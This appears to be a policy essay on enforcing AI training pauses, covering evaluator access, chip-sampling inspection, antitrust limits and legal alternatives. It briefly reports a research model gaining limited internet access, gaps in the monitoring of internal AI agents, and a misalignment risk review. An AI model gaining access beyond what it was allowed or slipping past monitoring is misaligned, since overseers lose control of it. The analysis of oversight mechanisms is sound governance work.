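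The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If OpenAI had given an arbitrator the right to order a halt, the arbitrator's ruling could therefore take effect almost at once.

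Between those two pauses, the companies came close to a public agreement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. On September 12, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies train on, had spoken against slowing down.

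On September 29, six AI companies joined President Trump in a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Slowing down was not among its main commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

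Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on November 30, was the longest of the year's pauses in training, but it may have had little effect on the field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors haven't stopped training.

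Nobody outside these companies could have enforced any of the pauses. Investors might sue a company that lied about having paused, but not one that openly changed its plans. OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. How much the rules would slow developers depends on both.

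### Embedded evaluators and arbitrators

A developer can now have outsiders on its premises who would notice a broken promise. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Amodei wants a law to require such access and says the White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry.

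| | Embedded evaluator | Labour arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Internal systems and staff, within an agreed scope | The evidence the two sides bring to a hearing |
| What they publish | Reports the company can't veto, though it can redact some material | A decision with reasons, often private |
| What they can order | Nothing | A remedy that a court will enforce |
| Who chooses them | The company | Both sides |

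Evaluators are much better than arbitrators at discovering problems. When researchers from the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, they found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs at the start. A union steward would have had trouble discovering this, and an arbitrator would have learned of it only if someone filed a complaint.

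But the evaluators can't stop a developer from going ahead. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It tentatively agreed, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An East Coast terminal owes a daily fine if an auditor finds a breach, but Anthropic faced no penalty for METR's finding beyond some embarrassment.

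Publishing the reports could still influence developers somewhat, because customers, staff and regulators read them. It would have more influence if a contract attached consequences to the findings. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train models above a certain size for three months, and each deposited $5 billion with a bank. METR, which already has staff at both companies, could report whether either had started a forbidden training run. An arbitrator would hear any dispute and could award a violator's deposit to the other company. The West Coast employers had a similar power in 1960, when they could withhold money from the dockers' fund after an illegal stoppage.

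If a secret run were worth $10 billion to the developer and METR had a 50% chance of finding it, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the run. METR would also need permission to use what it learned at one company in a case brought by another, and the developers would have to give up the right to dismiss METR during the pause.

### Finding a hidden training run

A dock crane is so large that a terminal can't use one without dockers, truckers and ship's crews noticing, but a training run is harder to detect because it consists of calculations inside a data centre. Satellite images can show the building and be used to estimate its power use. From outside, though, chips that train a new model look much like chips that answer customers' questions. A developer could keep selling its existing models during a pause, so a busy data centre would not by itself show that it was training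 a new one.

Size alone is an unreliable guide, because a developer could spread a training run across several sites. A contract that banned only large runs would also leave the developer free to look for more efficient methods, do more post-training or automate its research.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers ten ways to check compliance, including satellite images, energy use, customs records, inspections and devices on the chips themselves. Whistleblowing is among the cheapest. A large training run involves many people, and one engineer with a legal right to tell the evaluators could reveal activity that satellites would miss.

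Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the fullest account of how inspection might work.

1. Authorities track the advanced chips from the factory, so that a developer can't easily build an unknown data centre.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
3. The developer keeps a log of how it trained its models.
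4. Inspectors take a sample of chips, compare their records with the log, and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the log is true.

Sampling makes this practical because inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a developer used a fraction f of its chips for a hidden run and the inspectors picked n chips at random, their chance of hitting at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are in the hidden run, inspectors need to check 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 0.1% are, they need to check about 3,000. But they can only sample chips they know about, and private companies have no authority to track every chip that leaves a factory. The American developers could track their own chips and open their data centres to a neutral inspector, but they could do little about a data centre that C owned in another country.

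The inspectors would also see valuable secrets, so developers would want them to tell rivals only whether a developer had complied. The access that the East Coast clerks won required less secrecy, because a terminal's software shows who moved a container but reveals little that a competing port could use.

### Antitrust law and the labour exemption

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation can be a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that broke an unlawful pause might avoid the contract's penalty by arguing that the contract was void.

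AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the first such case on September 21, nine days after the executives' public exchange. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. A developer that decides alone to pause, as Anthropic did in November, faces little risk under this law. The risk is greater if a company announces that it will slow down if its competitors do, because a plaintiff can present the competitors' replies as acceptance of an offer.

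Employers who bargain together would face the same antitrust problem, since they jointly set what they will pay for labour. The courts therefore recognize a labour exemption, which protects many agreements reached through collective bargaining. Three Supreme Court cases define its limits.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the union had allegedly agreed with large coal companies not to oppose rapid mechanization in return for higher wages and welfare payments, and promised to impose the same wages on small mines that couldn't afford them. The Court held that a union may seek uniform wages on its own initiative, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on another. Under this rule, two AI developers could not use a friendly union to force a pause on a third.

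*Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea*, decided the same day, concerned Chicago butchers who had won a contract barring shops from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m. The rule limited when customers could buy meat, but the Court upheld it because it was closely tied to the butchers' working hours.

*Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) went further in protecting employers. After the National Football League's clubs and the players' union reached an impasse over pay for reserve players, the clubs jointly imposed a salary of $1,000 a week. A group of 235 players sued and won more than $30 million from a jury, but the Supreme Court ruled for the clubs by eight votes to one. It reasoned that multi-employer bargaining couldn't work if employers risked an antitrust suit whenever talks stalled.

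The clubs' agreement was exempt because it grew directly out of lawful bargaining, dealt with a mandatory subject of that bargaining, and concerned only the parties to it. A pause agreed by AI developers alone would meet none of these conditions, because it would involve no union or bargaining, its subject would be the companies' product, and their customers would bear much of the burden.

A real union of researchers might help with a narrower limit. Several developers could bargain with it jointly and agree that a person must review every experiment an AI agent runs. They could then argue that this was a staffing rule like those on the docks, and *Jewel Tea* suggests that a court might accept the rule's effect on customers. The developers couldn't create the union for this purpose, because American labour law forbids employers to dominate one.

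Arguing that an agreement between developers improves safety may not protect it from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably stops agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. Another warns that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

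A case against carmakers shows why courts are suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American manufacturers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. They too had allegedly agreed on the pace of a technology, and drivers and city residents would have breathed dirtier air as a result.

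In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The form of a pause matters under antitrust law. "Nobody trains for six months" limits output directly. "Nobody trains until an outside tester confirms that thieves can't steal the model" looks more like an ordinary safety standard, because each company can resume as soon as it passes. The second version would probably be easier to defend, but a developer with good security might hardly slow down at all.

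### Proposals for legal cover

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The measures closest to adoption are narrower.

- Sharing information: the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, deals with how antitrust law applies when companies share the risks of frontier models. In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Google's John Connell said that it would also let companies work together on standards and benchmarks.
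- Good faith: an amendment published by the House Rules Committee denies immunity if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.
- The defence bill: Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence legislation.
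- Guidance: the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but several favoured such letters.

A business review letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit like the one filed in September. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence in antitrust cases. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. AI developers could use the same procedure to agree on a pause, but only if the administration wanted one.

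The administration has shown little sympathy for the companies' request, officially describing it as "moat-digging", or an attempt to shut out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a structure for safety talks.

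The suspicion is fair for some kinds of pause. If every developer had to stop where it was, the leaders would keep their lead and could go on selling their models, while newcomers would have nothing to sell. A limit only on models more capable than any now on the market would instead hold back the leaders and let everyone else catch up. An exemption restricted to this second kind of agreement would answer much of the charge that a pause protects the leaders from competition.

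### Law or treaty instead

Unlike a contract, a law could bind every developer in the country, require chips to be tracked and compel inspections. A company that obeyed it also wouldn't be making an agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts argues for this kind of regulation because the major developers have already shown that their incentives don't favour safety.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A contract among the leading companies would let them choose the length of the pause, the exceptions and the arbitrator. In the docks and studios, a union with different interests had to agree to all of these.

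Amodei also wants legislation. In his November essay, he proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules on how fast frontier AI advances. In the July letter, AI staff asked government for similar tools. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. A private contract is unlikely to bind rivals for 14 years. Even the East Coast dockers, who can strike to renew their ban on full automation, have it in a contract that lasts only six years.

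Only an agreement between governments could cover Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He notes that the White House has so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't limit training in either country.

The main reply is that governments are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that needs a whole day to greet another tree. Three or four companies could agree on a threshold and sign a contract in a few weeks, while Congress might debate the same threshold for years. The companies could also revise the contract as they learned more, which is hard to do with a treaty.

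Speed is an advantage of a contract, but the contract would still need the government's permission to be safe from antitrust suits. Ocean carriers can file certain agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, and an agreement that takes effect after the Commission's review is exempt from antitrust law. Congress could let AI developers file a pause agreement the same way, with a named inspector, a deposit and an end date. Private companies would write the terms quickly, and a public body could object before they took effect. The arrangement would cover A and B, but the government would still have to deal with C.
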